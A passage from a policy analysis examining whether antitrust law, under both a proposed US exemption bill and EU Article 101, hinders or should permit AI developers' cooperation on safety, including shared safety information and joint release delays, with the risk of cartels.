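European Union law also covers informal cooperation. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits both agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition, and it lists limiting technical development as an example. A joint slowdown would closely fit that example.

But the same article allows an agreement that promotes technical or economic progress, if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable, and competition survives. EU rules also exempt some joint research automatically. Felstead quotes the rationale that cooperation is most likely to bring progress when companies contribute complementary skills. Competitors qualify for the automatic exemption only if their combined market share is at most 25 per cent, and the leading AI developers together would probably exceed that. They would then have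 to judge for themselves whether a safety agreement met the general conditions, and an American exemption would not protect them if they judged wrongly.

Technical cooperation between rivals can break competition law, as a European case shows. Engineers from Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen met regularly to discuss a system for cleaning diesel exhaust. In 2021 the European Commission found that the companies had used these meetings to avoid competing to clean exhaust better than the law required. It fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total. Daimler paid no fine because it had reported the cartel.

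### Could safety talks become a cartel?

The German carmakers had much of what Kale and colleagues would look for in a good alliance, including regular contact between people who understood each other's work. Trust helps rivals keep promises to each other, whether or not those promises are good for the public. Cartels often last for years without enforceable contracts, and personal relationships seem to be part of the reason.

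AI developers could profit from a slowdown even if it did nothing for safety. Suppose two developers each plan to spend 30 on a new model. If only one releases its model, it takes business worth 50 from the other. If both release theirs, they keep their market shares and earn no more than before, so each is 30 worse off. Competition forces both to spend the money, and customers get better models. An agreement to wait would save each developer 30 at the customers' expense.

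Two companies waiting would look the same to an outsider whether their motive was safety or money. The bill addresses this by requiring safety to be almost the only purpose of the pause. But a sincere pause also saves 30, and executives would notice. Honest developers could lose their protection if a court counted that saving as a purpose. If the court considered only the reasons companies wrote down, careful wording could protect dishonest developers.

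Schnabel and Crane believe the safeguards make abuse highly unlikely. This is convincing for exchanges of information. A list of suspicious accounts or a collection of jailbreaks contains little that would help companies raise prices, and the bill's protection for sharing explicitly does not permit price-fixing, dividing markets, boycotts or exchanges of price information.

The bill's safeguards are weaker for delays than for sharing. Its explicit list of forbidden conduct covers only sharing. Companies must notify the Justice Department before a delay but don't need its approval, and the bill doesn't limit how long the delay can last. The department must also keep the notice secret, so customers and smaller competitors might never learn why a model was late. Felstead had proposed protecting only pauses that came from a "transparent, time-limited, and reviewable process". The bill would come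 closer to that if it set a fixed end date for each delay, required an outside evaluator to confirm the risk, and made each notice public after a few months.

The danger of collusion also depends on which employees have ties to rivals. A security engineer usually has no power over prices or release dates, so a friendship between engineers at rival developers is of limited use to a cartel. Chief executives control both, and in the citric acid cartel senior executives agreed on the broad terms. Developers could reduce the risk by leaving most safety cooperation to technical staff and keeping sales staff out of it, which would also make it harder for a partner to exploit what it learned.

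A slowdown can't work this way, because only senior executives can commit a company to one. The planned standards authority could help by letting executives deal with an independent body instead of each other. But it might also write rules that shut out newcomers, as Ferguson fears. On balance, the case for protecting exchanges of safety information is strong, but an exemption for joint delays should require much more public scrutiny than the bill provides.

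### Does legal doubt keep ties from forming?

Trust between firms grows from repeated contact, and company lawyers can prevent that contact even when it would be legal. Schnabel and Crane report that employees of leading developers often say in private that lawyers' worries about antitrust are a central reason they don't collaborate more. A researcher who wants to discuss a new danger with a rival's staff may have to wait for a legal review, and may not bother to ask for one when busy.

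Chris Meserole, the executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, testified that members "had to take a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even when discussing how to detect distillation, the copying of a model by training on its answers. They had not discussed how to counter it. The companies were cautious even though distillation hurt all of them and the government wanted them to fight it.

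A small chance of a lawsuit can be enough to end cooperation. In the worked example, each firm gains 4 a year by cooperating, and a firm that cheats gains 20 but loses future cooperation worth 36. Suppose cooperating also brings a 1 per cent chance each year of a lawsuit costing 300. The expected cost is 3 a year, which reduces the yearly gain from cooperating to 1 and the value of future cooperation to 9. The firm would now do better to cheat, even though nobody has sued it and a court might well have ruled in its favour.

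Legal uncertainty may also affect who forms ties with rivals. Policy chiefs and executives can easily ask lawyers to clear a meeting in advance, but researchers and engineers are more likely to need a quick conversation about something they have just found. If lawyers mainly block these informal contacts, relational capital will build up among the people who know least about the technical dangers. Most of the Frontier Model Forum's official representatives have policy jobs, which would fit this pattern, but companies might choose such people for an industry body anyway.

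The law may not be the main obstacle. Companies that don't want to share can use antitrust as an excuse, and several of those that blame it would benefit from an exemption. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without an exemption. Felstead suggests that they may have tested only released models partly because they feared regulators, but protecting trade secrets would have been reason enough. Schnabel and Crane acknowledge that competition and personal rivalries also limit cooperation.

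The effect of competition law would be easier to measure if Congress protected only some kinds of sharing, for example by exempting work against distillation but not other safety work. If developers then began working together against distillation within months, while their exchanges on other dangers stayed the same, uncertainty about the law had probably been holding them back. If nothing changed, the reluctance more likely came from the companies themselves.
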